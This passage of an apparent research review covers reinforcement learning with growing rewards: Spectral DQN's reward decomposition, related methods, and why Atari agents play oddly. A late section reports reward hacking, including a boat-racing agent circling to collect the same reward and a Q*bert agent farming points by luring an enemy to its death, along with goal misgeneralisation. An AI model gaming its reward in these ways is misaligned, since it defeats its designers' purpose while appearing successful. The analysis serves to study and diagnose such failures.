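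Spectral DQN splits each reward into components between -1 and 1 and learns a separate action value for each component. A small reward activates only the lowest component, while a large one activates higher components too. Dann and Thangarajah call the components frequencies, hence the method's name.

### How the split works

Number the components from 0 and choose a base $b$. Component $i$ of a reward $r$ is

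$$r^{(i)} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{|r| - c_i}{b^i}\right)\right), \qquad c_i = 1 + b + \dots + b^{i-1}$$

with $c_0 = 0$. The components behave like buckets that fill in order. In base 2 the buckets hold 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two, which leaves 3.5 points for the third. That bucket is then 87.5% full and the fourth stays empty, so with four components the code is (1, 1, 0.875, 0). Multiplying each component by the size of its bucket recovers the reward: 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 + 0 = 6.5.

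Returns are discounted sums of rewards, so they split in the same way:

$$G_t = \sum_i b^i\, G_t^{(i)}$$

The table applies this to the made-up task with 1,000 rewards of 1 followed by 1,000 rewards of 100, using base 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Component | Weight | Reward of 1 | Reward of 100 | Return at the start of the early phase | Return at the start of the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
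| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 5 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0 | 1 each | 0.004 each | 100 each |
| 6 | 64 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.002 | 57.8 |
| Weighted total | | 1 | 100 | 100.4 | 10,000 |

The full return grows a hundredfold between the two phases, but no component's return exceeds 100. In general, none can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which meets the first requirement. Component 0 has the same return at the start of both phases, so early states still matter for learning it after the agent has found the late rewards.

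Component 0 also equals the clipped reward, so Spectral DQN predicts how much clipped reward its policy will collect, as an ordinary DQN does, and uses the other components to track the reward that clipping discards.

The unweighted sum of the components grows roughly like a logarithm of the reward. In base 2, a reward of 7 gives 3, which is exactly $\log_2(7+1)$, and a reward of 6.5 gives 2.875, close to $\log_2(6.5+1) \approx 2.907$. Unlike target compression, however, this method isn't biased against gambles. An even chance of 1,000 points or nothing gives an average of 0.5 in each of components 0 to 8 and about 0.48 in component 9. The weighted total is 500, so the agent correctly prefers the gamble to a certain 400.

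### Why not use binary digits?

An ordinary binary code would also split a whole-number reward into bounded parts, but similar rewards could have completely different codes:

| Reward | Spectral code | Binary code, lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 6 | (1, 1, 0.75, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 7 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| 8 | (1, 1, 1, 0.125) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

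Raising a reward from 7 to 8 changes all four binary digits, but it changes the spectral code in only one place, by 0.125. The lowest binary digit only records whether a reward is odd or even, which usually has nothing to do with playing well. A late reward of 1,024 would set the lowest ten binary digits to zero, so the components that learned from small rewards would receive zero reward for it.

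A larger base needs fewer components but leaves larger differences in reward size within each one. Seven components in base 10 cover rewards up to 1,111,111, while base 2 needs 21. In base 10, however, rewards of 2 and 11 both fall in component 1, where they become 0.1 and 1, a tenfold difference.

### Spectral Q-learning with a table

The tabular algorithm, Spectral Q-learning, keeps one table per component. To choose an action, the agent adds up the weighted entries:

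$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i b^i\, Q^{(i)}(s,a)$$

It then takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional exploration. After receiving a reward and reaching the next state $s'$, it finds the best next action by the same total, $a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Finally, it updates every table using that one action:

$$Q^{(i)}(s,a) \leftarrow Q^{(i)}(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^{(i)} + \gamma\, Q^{(i)}(s',a^*) - Q^{(i)}(s,a)\right]$$

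Dann and Thangarajah prove that this matches ordinary Q-learning as long as every reward is within the range that the components cover. Suppose the weighted tables initially add up to the Q-learning table, and both agents receive the same experience. Multiplying each component's update by $b^i$ and adding the results gives the Q-learning update, because the reward components add up to $r$ and the next-state terms add up to $\gamma Q(s',a^*)$, which equals $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ since $a^*$ has the highest total. By induction, the tables agree after every update. If a reward exceeds the range, its components add up to the upper limit instead, and the algorithm matches Q-learning with rewards clipped at that limit.

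The proof requires all the tables to use the same next action. If each used its own best action, the total could be too high. Suppose there is no discounting, and one action leads to ten rewards of 1 while another leads to a single reward of 7. In base 2, the first action has values of 10, 0 and 0 in components 0, 1 and 2, and the second has a value of 1 in each. Taking the maximum separately in each component gives 10 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 16, although the better action is worth only 10.

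Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already found this problem when splitting rewards by source. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they showed that separate Q-learners lead to a suboptimal overall policy. Learners using Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, can reach the optimal one.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) explains how the error can paralyse an agent. Suppose the agent can wait or go to one of two goals, each worth 1 to a different learner, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Each learner assumes that it will control the next move, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ each values waiting at 0.99. The learners' values sum to 1.98 for waiting but only 1 for going to a goal, so the agent waits forever.

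It isn't clear whether Spectral DQN has this problem. Its tabular algorithm uses a shared next action, but the loss that Dann and Thangarajah give for the deep version takes a separate maximum for each component. Even so, the damage may be limited. A larger reward scores at least as high as a smaller one in every component, so when the choice is between single rewards arriving at the same time, the largest is the best choice for every component. The best choice can differ between components only when the agent has to trade the size of rewards against their number or delay.

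### The deep version

Spectral DQN uses one network with 21 outputs per action, so a game with six actions needs 126 outputs. In base 2, 21 components cover rewards up to 2,097,151, which is enough for the final point of Exponential Pong.

The final layer starts at zero. This matters because the weights are so large that a typical starting output of 0.01 in component 20 would add more than 10,000 points to an action value. When the layer starts at zero, a component that has never received a reward has targets and outputs of zero, so it adds nothing until the agent finds a reward large enough to activate it.

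The agent also divides each component's loss by the variance of that component's targets:

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{20} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\left(y^{(i)} - Q^{(i)}(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the component's training target and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance. A derivation by Lee and colleagues supports this choice. They show that when a network has adapted to larger rewards, the gradient of its value loss grows roughly with the square of the reward scale. The variance also grows with the square of the reward scale, so dividing by it cancels this growth.

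Without splitting, a 1% error in the made-up task adds 10,000 times as much squared loss at the start of the late phase as at the start of the early phase. With splitting, the targets have a variance of about 220 in component 0 and about 2,000 in each of components 1 to 5, whose returns are mostly near zero early on and near 100 later. A 1% error in every component's estimate then produces a total weighted loss only about 1.7 times as large at the start of the late phase as at the start of the early phase.

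Variance weighting could still cause a large update when the agent first discovers a late phase with a new size of reward. If one target in a thousand is 1 and the rest are 0, the variance is about 0.001, so the weighting multiplies the loss on that rare target by about a thousand.

Dann and Thangarajah found that exponential loss weights failed. If these weights grow at the same rate as the component weights, the loss for component 20 counts about a million times as much as the loss for component 0, so the late phase would dominate training again.

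Splitting the rewards by itself would make no difference in a table or a linear model with fixed features. If all components use the same step size and the same next action, their weighted updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update, as in the proof. The benefit in a deep network must therefore come from the shared lower layers, which receive bounded and balanced errors, or from the loss weights and the optimiser.

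### Results on the two test games

Spectral DQN got much further than Pop-Art and target compression in Ponglantis and Exponential Pong. So, in these games, a value-based agent can handle extreme progressivity without discarding information about reward size.

The way the two games' rewards are encoded may explain this. In Ponglantis, a *Pong* point activates only component 0, while an *Atlantis* reward of 1,000 fills components 0 to 8 and 95.5% of component 9. *Atlantis* rewards therefore mostly affect outputs that had been close to zero, and the *Pong* targets in component 0 stay on the same scale.

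In Exponential Pong, a reward of $2^k$ fills components 0 to $k-1$ and adds $1/2^k$ to component $k$. So a reward of 128 fills seven components, and each further point the agent wins activates roughly one more. Component 0 receives 1 for every point won and -1 for every point lost, as in ordinary *Pong*.

This makes the missing comparison with reward clipping more important. An agent trained on component 0 alone would probably win nearly every rally, so Spectral DQN's success may come largely from that component, with the other 20 doing little harm. Training such an agent would show how much the others contribute.

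In Ponglantis, the agent has to win at *Pong* to reach *Atlantis*, so clipped and unclipped rewards encourage similar play there too. The game would test the higher components better if the agent had to choose between winning more points in *Pong* and moving on to *Atlantis*.

### Results on six standard games

Dann and Thangarajah also compared the agents on six standard Atari games that do not obviously favour their method. Spectral DQN comfortably beat both other agents in three games and did worse than one of them in one game. This is a good result, since a method designed for extreme cases of progressive rewards could easily make an agent worse at other games. They report learning curves rather than a table of final scores, and six games are too few to estimate an average advantage across Atari.

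The details of the design matter, because an ablation of the agent was disastrous in four of the six games.

Growing rewards alone do not explain the gains in the standard games, and Dann and Thangarajah suggest that their method may have other advantages. It may help whenever a game mixes small and large rewards, in any order. Some of the gains may also come from avoiding target compression's bias against gambles. Predicting 21 quantities instead of one might help the shared layers learn more useful features, even if the rewards were not split by size. Particular games may have their own explanations, such as an inflated value of dying in *Centipede*.

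A control experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Fatemi and Tavakoli describe an ensemble in which every channel receives the full reward and the weights add up to one. An agent with 21 such channels would make as many predictions as Spectral DQN without splitting rewards by size. If it achieved the same gains, the split could not be the reason for them.

### Where the method could fail

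The hardest problem arises when the agent chooses an action, because it multiplies each component's error by that component's weight. An error of 0.01 in component 9 shifts an action value by about 5 points, more than any single reward in *Pong*. In component 20, even an error of 0.000001 shifts it by about 1 point. Even if the network learns the low components very accurately, a small error in a high component may make the agent choose the wrong early action. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that in their own way of splitting rewards, too, a small error in a heavily weighted channel can overshadow the lower ones.

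Errors that are equal for every action cancel out, and the zero start prevents the problem until the agent finds large rewards. The results on the two test games suggest that the problem is manageable after that too, but only for the skills those games require. A game in which early actions don't affect the late rewards would be a harder test, because any difference between actions in the high components would be error.

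The number of components is also fixed in advance. If an investor's first gain is 1 and gains grow by 2% per step, they exceed the range of 21 base-2 components after about 735 steps, and the agent then treats all larger gains as equal. Adding one component roughly doubles the range, so this is a mild limit if the designer has some idea of the largest reward. C51 has a similar problem with its fixed range of bins. Chang and colleagues address it by learning the range during training, but Spectral DQN has no equivalent method.

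Spectral DQN cannot separate rewards smaller than 1. If a task's rewards grow from 0.001 to 1, they all fall in component 0, so that component's rewards still grow a thousandfold. The designer therefore has to scale the rewards so that the smallest important one is not far below 1.

Splitting rewards by size doesn't help when they become more frequent rather than larger, because the return in each active component still grows, as it does with clipped rewards.

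Overlapping components could also create a false link between small and large rewards. Component 0 gives the same signal for a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000, which encourages the network to form similar representations of the situations that lead to them. This helps if the same skill earns both rewards, as in Exponential Pong. If they require different behaviour, the network has to use the higher components to tell the situations apart.

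A network with more outputs also has more to learn. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which splits rewards to help designers understand what an agent has learned, describes several component values as harder to predict than one combined value.

### Splitting values by time or by source

Other researchers have split values according to how far away the rewards are. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, use a series of increasing discount factors and learn the differences between neighbouring value functions:

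$$W_0 = V_{\gamma_0}, \qquad W_z = V_{\gamma_z} - V_{\gamma_{z-1}}$$

$V_{\gamma_z}$ is the value of a state under discount factor $\gamma_z$. The differences add up to the value with the longest horizon. Each difference has its own Bellman equation, so the agent can learn it separately. The agent learns $W_0$ from the game's rewards. For each later difference, the reward is the next state's value under the shorter horizon, multiplied by the gap between the two discount factors. By default, each horizon is twice as long as the previous one. The agent can learn short-horizon values quickly and then use them to help learn the longer ones. The method improved performance in Atari games with frequent rewards. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends it to Q-learning.

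Splitting by time does not remove progressivity. In the made-up task, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 split the value into about 10 and 90 at the start, and into 1,000 and 9,000 at the start of the late phase, so both parts still grow about a hundredfold.

Romoff and colleagues also prove that, with a linear approximator and suitably matched settings, their method gives the same estimates as ordinary TD learning. Any improvement from their method or from Spectral DQN has to come from treating the parts differently, for example by giving them different learning rates.

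Splitting rewards by source means giving each kind of reward its own value function, which can be simpler because it may depend on only a few features of the state. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to achieve above-human performance in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Someone normally has to identify the sources beforehand, but *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that learns the split without such knowledge.

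Splitting rewards by source may help with progressive rewards in some tasks but not in others. In Ponglantis, the two games are natural sources, so each value function would handle rewards of roughly one size. In *Video Pinball*, the same bumper gives small rewards at some times and large ones at others, so a split by source would put both in the same value function.

### Later methods

No later method appears to build directly on Spectral DQN. The closest is a proposal by Fatemi and Tavakoli, which does not cite it. They describe two ways of splitting rewards between 0 and 100 into channels for 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. The first uses only the channel that matches the reward's size, so 50 becomes (0, 0, 0.5), with weights of 1, 10 and 100. The second fills the channels in order, as Spectral DQN does, so 50 becomes (1, 1, 0.444). Its weights must be 1, 9 and 90, the widths of the ranges,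 for the parts to add up to the original reward.

They point out that filling the channels in order gives each one rewards more often. If each reward activated only one channel, the lowest channel would get no reward in the late phase and would learn only that this phase seems worthless.

Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that a large family of such methods converges to the optimal action values when the values are stored in a table, if all channels use the same next action. Spectral Q-learning belongs to this family when its components cover all the rewards. Each channel can also have its own non-linear mapping, and Fatemi and Tavakoli conjecture that channel weights could change during training. But they did not test either way of splitting rewards by size.

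Later Atari experiments in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) also divide rewards by size, but to study agents that predict how several kinds of reward vary together. In *Up'n Down*, for example, they separate the 400 points for destroying an enemy car, the 100 for reaching a flag and the 10 for staying alive. In several of the six games tested, the paper's agent did not outperform an existing one that predicts only the total return.

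*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) uses the same set-up. In *Air Raid*, rewards of 25, 50, 75 and 100 each go into their own channel at their original size. A reward of 100 therefore leaves the other three channels at zero, and the channels are not limited to a common range.

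## What agents learn to do when value estimates are distorted

Strange play is only weak evidence of distorted value estimates. Suppose a pinball agent keeps hitting bumpers but never tries to raise the multiplier. If its designers clipped the rewards, the multiplier is worth nothing in training, and the agent may be playing well by that altered objective. An agent trained on the real score might instead have learned the wrong action values. Or the game might have a quirk, such as subtracting points whenever the multiplier changes, in which case avoiding the multiplier would be correct.

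Only the agent that misestimates has distorted values, and even then growing rewards may not be the cause.

### Agents with an altered objective

The clearest documented case comes from *Ms. Pac-Man*. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Double DQN with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, since both earned a reward of 1. When they replaced clipping with Pop-Art, the agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. This evidence strongly links the objective to the behaviour, because the agent's play changed as one would expect from the change in rewards.

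Clipping rewards changes an agent's objective but doesn't always lower its score. Schaul and colleagues plotted each training episode's score against its number of non-zero rewards. An agent with clipped rewards should seek more rewards, and one with unclipped rewards should seek a higher total. They found this pattern in several games, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Alien* the agent with clipped rewards could still reach the higher score. A simplified objective can be easier to learn, and that may outweigh the loss of information about reward size. These findings don't contradict the Double DQN result, because the agent was a version of R2D2.

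In *Bowling*, clipping makes a strike worth no more than a single pin. Pohlen and colleagues consider a simplified game with one throw, where clipping makes every policy that hits at least one pin optimal. In the full game, clipping could even make a strike worse than hitting one pin with each ball. If the game credits each ball separately, hitting one pin with each of two balls earns a total reward of 2, while a strike earns 1 and ends the frame.

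Pohlen and colleagues' scores for *Bowling* fit this account. Rainbow scored 30.0, slightly below the 35.2 of random play, while their agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, scored 216.3. But their agent also had an expert's demonstrations and a longer horizon, so the difference can't be attributed to clipping alone.

A short horizon also changes the objective, even when the agent receives the true rewards. Dann and Thangarajah point out that in *Bowling* the reward arrives about 100 frames after the player releases the ball, and that a spare delays it by another 100 frames. At four frames per action, the extra delay is 25 steps, which multiplies the reward by about 0.36 when $\gamma = 0.96$. A spare is worth at most 20 points, which are discounted to 7.2, so an agent with perfect value estimates would prefer to knock down nine pins and collect 9 points sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$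 the factor is 0.78, and a spare is the better choice if the next ball knocks down at least two pins. This calculation describes the best policy, and Dann and Thangarajah do not report an agent that chose nine pins over a spare.

Van Hasselt and colleagues observed something similar in *Time Pilot*. Their Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer approach scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the short horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ as one reason, but this explanation is still a conjecture. Training the Pop-Art agent with a longer horizon would test it, if learning stayed stable.

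When outcomes are random, target compression can also lead an agent to prefer a guaranteed 400 points to a 50% chance of 1,000.

Designers sometimes alter the objective precisely because rewards grow. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team battle game. A character that struggles to kill one weak enemy early in a match can often kill many with a single stroke by the end, so late play produces far more reward. The paper warns that, without a correction, learning "focuses entirely on the later stages". Its remedy multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

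$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the match began. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.1. Destroying a third-tier tower then earns 0.45 instead of 4.5, while winning still earns 5.

The OpenAI Five warning is evidence that engineers on a large project took growing rewards seriously, but it explains a design choice and is not an experimental result. OpenAI Five also learns a policy directly, so it does not test the argument about Q-learning. The scaling also makes a tower destroyed early worth more than the same tower destroyed late, which acts like extra discounting.

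When a training episode ends can change the agent's goal as much as the rewards do. Pohlen and colleagues note that most Atari researchers end the episode whenever the agent loses a life. Any later rewards then count for zero, even if the agent has two lives left, which makes it averse to risk. In *Video Pinball*, if bumper values carry over between balls, the agent would also treat losing its first ball as losing everything it had built up.

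Ending episodes too early can make an agent reckless instead. In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so if each training episode covers a single trip, the robot should learn to take the direct route. Over 100 trips, however, the direct route averages only about 5,600 points, compared with 8,000 for the safe route, because the robot has a 63% chance of being destroyed along the way. A robot trained on single trips would therefore choose the worse route for the long run even if its value estimates for one trip were perfect.

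### Agents that misestimate the right objective

The best example of misestimation with progressive rewards is the agent with target compression that got stuck at middling scores in Exponential Pong. Dann and Thangarajah also found that Spectral DQN's score in that game rose suddenly at around 25 million frames, about when its percentage errors fell below 5%. The timing supports a link between errors and play but doesn't establish which came first, because better play also gives an agent more data from which to correct its estimates.

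In *Centipede*, a remedy may itself have distorted the value estimates. This was the only standard game where Spectral DQN clearly did worse than target compression. The game gives a stream of small rewards when the player loses a life. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that Spectral DQN might therefore overestimate the return from dying, because its overlapping components encourage it to associate small rewards with large ones.

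They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the life-loss signal that all their agents used complicates it. Such a signal usually sets the value of everything after a lost life to zero. If it did so here, the small rewards could raise the value of dying only if some of them arrived before the signal, or if the network confused the screens before and after it. Recording the predicted value of each component just before the agent loses a life could test this explanation. If it is right, the high components should predict rewards that never arrive.

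*Skiing* provides better evidence that inaccurate values can limit performance. According to Schaul and colleagues, the game gives large negative rewards at every step, so the correct values are far below zero, but a new network's estimates start near zero. They found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they changed only the value network's starting bias, setting it to match the average return, performance improved sooner and passed the human level after 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57.

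The comparison with Agent57 involves two very different agents, but the comparison between starting biases is controlled, with three runs per setting. The bias shifts every action's estimate equally, so it doesn't change which action looks best at the start. It probably helps because the network no longer has to spend hundreds of millions of frames learning a large constant before it can learn the small differences between actions. The rewards in this experiment don't grow within an episode, so it supports only the general claim that badly scaled values can delay good play.

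A recent case concerns excessive caution. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, rebuilt the first level of the game and trained a DQN and three agents that store values in tables. Reaching the flagpole earned 100 points, dying cost 50, and jumping on an enemy earned 5. Each agent had 10,000 episodes and five runs:

| Agent | Win rate with enemies | Enemies defeated per episode |
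|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (learns from complete returns) | 94.9% | 3.28 |
| Q-learning | 86.5% | 3.76 |
| Sarsa | 84.4% | 3.78 |
| DQN | 76.4% | 1.38 |

Ponnock and Ho conclude that the DQN learned to avoid enemies. They believe the penalty of 50 produced a signal in the shared network strong enough to outweigh the 5 points for defeating an enemy. They measured how few enemies the DQN defeated, but did not test this explanation separately.

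Avoiding enemies may be reasonable. An agent that dies loses 50 points and usually misses the 100 for winning, so attacking an enemy for 5 points is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of death by less than about 3 percentage points. The tabular agents defeated more enemies and still won more often, which suggests that a better policy was available. But the researchers measured win rates during training, when the DQN took random actions 5% of the time and the others 1%. On a level that takes about 100 steps to the right, that is about five random actions instead of one, which may explain some of the DQN's extra deaths.

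The penalty also stays the same size throughout the level, so the rewards vary but do not grow. Ponnock and Ho also cut the level into six segments and rearranged them, which barely changed the results. The DQN won 76.4% of episodes with the original order, 77.0% with the reverse order and 76.2% on average with random orders. They attribute this to the replay memory, which mixes experience from all parts of the level. If the difficulty depended on small rewards coming before large ones, the order should have mattered more.

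In a simpler version without blocks or enemies, the DQN won only 10.6% of episodes, while every tabular agent won at least 98.8%. Ponnock and Ho argue that deaths filled the replay memory and left too few positive experiences. Adding blocks worth 1 or 3 points raised the DQN's win rate to 93.4%, an improvement they attribute to the more varied rewards. However, the version with blocks also gave the network 56 values describing nearby tiles, instead of only a position and a jump phase, and this richer input could explain the improvement just as well.

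The opposite mistake, neglecting small rewards, might matter in *Video Pinball*. Dann and Thangarajah point out that the game's spinners give one point per hit but can greatly change the ball's speed and direction. An agent whose training gives tiny rewards almost no weight might never learn to recognise what the spinners do. They suggest this as one possible reason Spectral DQN did well in the game, but nobody has shown that it happens.

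### Odd rewards

In *Asterix*, the score counter has six digits and resets to zero at a million. The agent's reward is the change in the counter, so crossing the limit gives it a reward of about -1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues observe that the ideal policy is to stop collecting points just before the counter resets. An agent that did this might look broken, even though it would be maximising the score.

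Schaul and colleagues do not report an agent that learned to stop. They blame Pop-Art's repeated collapses in this game on the reset, a rare extreme reward.

Their settings may have added to the problem. With a statistics step size of 0.001, Pop-Art should never produce a normalised target larger than about 32 in magnitude. But they also capped the scale at 1,000 for stability, which removes this guarantee when targets are very large and the agent needs it. With the cap, a target of -1,000,000 becomes about -1,000.

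An agent's recorded score can also fall when its play improves. If the counter resets at one million, an agent that earns 1,050,000 points in one game finishes with a recorded score of 50,000. Adding one million to both the reward and the reported score at each reset corrects this. If training then becomes stable, the odd reward at the reset was causing the instability.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

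Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Kotaku quotes Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who collects examples, as saying the term refers to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Her classic case is an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles and hit the same reward repeatedly.

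TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* describes a similar case. Instead of trying to complete the level, the agent lured an enemy to its death. The agent lost a life each time but scored enough points to earn a new one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. This strategy is worthwhile only if the agent's objective includes points earned after losing a life, so ending each training episode when a life was lost would probably have prevented it.

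In both examples the agent is good at earning its reward, which an agent with badly distorted values usually is not. The examples are harder to distinguish from an altered objective. Researchers who clip rewards in *Bowling* knowingly accept that strikes lose their extra value, whereas the designers of a boat race presumably didn't expect an agent to go in circles. In both cases, though, the agent could be maximising the reward it has.

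In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct and the agent earns plenty of it, but the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it trained on. For example, an agent that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level during training may learn to run to the right, and keep running past a coin placed elsewhere. This failure appears when the situation changes, while the damage from progressive rewards should appear during training on the original task.

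| Explanation | Does the agent earn much of its training reward? | Does that reward match the designer's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered objective | Usually | No, and the designer knows it |
| Misestimated values | No | Yes |
| Odd reward | It can | Not at the point where the quirk occurs |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No, and the designer overlooked it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes in training, often not elsewhere | Yes |

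### Telling the causes apart

The most informative way to test the agent's choices is to restart the game from a saved position, force each action in turn, let the agent play on, and record both the discounted training reward and the real score. If the agent's usual choice earns the most training reward but not the highest score, the agent has an altered objective. If another action earns more training reward, the agent has misestimated the values. If the usual choice is best by both measures but still looks wrong, the next step is to inspect the raw rewards for a quirk like the one in *Asterix*, or for a loophole.

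This takes many restarts when the game involves chance. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 points and two actions differ by 1 point, reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point takes about 20,000 restarts per action. The results also depend on how the agent plays afterwards, so raising the multiplier may look worthless only because the agent hasn't yet learned to use it.

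Even when the value estimates are wrong, weak early play combined with strong late play isn't enough to show that growing rewards are the cause. In a small test described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a version of the agent trained without the detailed rewards seemed to play the beginning of the match less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. It had no growing stream of small rewards, so a long delay before the final result can produce the same pattern.

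Plotting percentage TD errors by phase, as Dann and Thangarajah did, gives a better indication of whether late rewards are damaging early play. If they are, early errors should rise soon after the agent reaches the late phase. In Exponential Pong, Spectral DQN's errors at each new high score dropped quickly, while those at lower scores stayed stable.

Fedus and colleagues keep the target network fixed while they take such measurements, so any change in the errors comes from the shared weights. Their results for *Q\*bert* also show that errors alone are not enough to judge the harm to an agent's decisions. Training on later segments consistently increased the errors in the opening, yet giving the later part of the game to a separate agent brought no significant improvement, so the larger errors apparently did little harm.

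Testing whether value errors change decisions requires comparing them with the action gaps in early states, because a large error shared by every action does less harm than a small one that favours the wrong action. Dann and Thangarajah report errors but not action gaps, so the claim that inaccurate values lead to bad moves in Exponential Pong remains an inference.

The Memento experiment starts episodes in the late phase to test whether an agent could learn that phase if it didn't also have to remember the early one. Fedus and colleagues took an episode from the trained agent's replay memory and started a new agent at the first moment when the score reached its maximum. They attributed most of the cases without improvement to poor starting positions, such as ones the agent could not escape. Using several positions raised the share of games that improved, though the median gain was smaller.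 With progressive rewards, success from a late start would show that the late phase is not simply too hard, but it would not show whether large rewards or unfamiliar screens caused the interference.

In the original Ponglantis, where *Atlantis* follows *Pong*, Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond *Pong*. It still did poorly when Dann and Thangarajah divided the late rewards by 10, and learned reliably only when they divided them by 100. They judged every version by its original score, so the smaller rewards could not distort the comparison. When they put *Atlantis* first, all the agents improved steadily. For Pop-Art, these results are strong evidence that large rewards after a low-reward phase cause the failure, but they don't show what happens inside the network.

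The same test would be harder to interpret in a game where the two phases compete. If *Time Pilot* gave smaller rewards for advancing, the agent would probably stop rushing at the mothership and might score more, but it would do so even if its value estimates had always been accurate. The test works in Ponglantis because the agent should win at *Pong* however large the rewards in *Atlantis* are.
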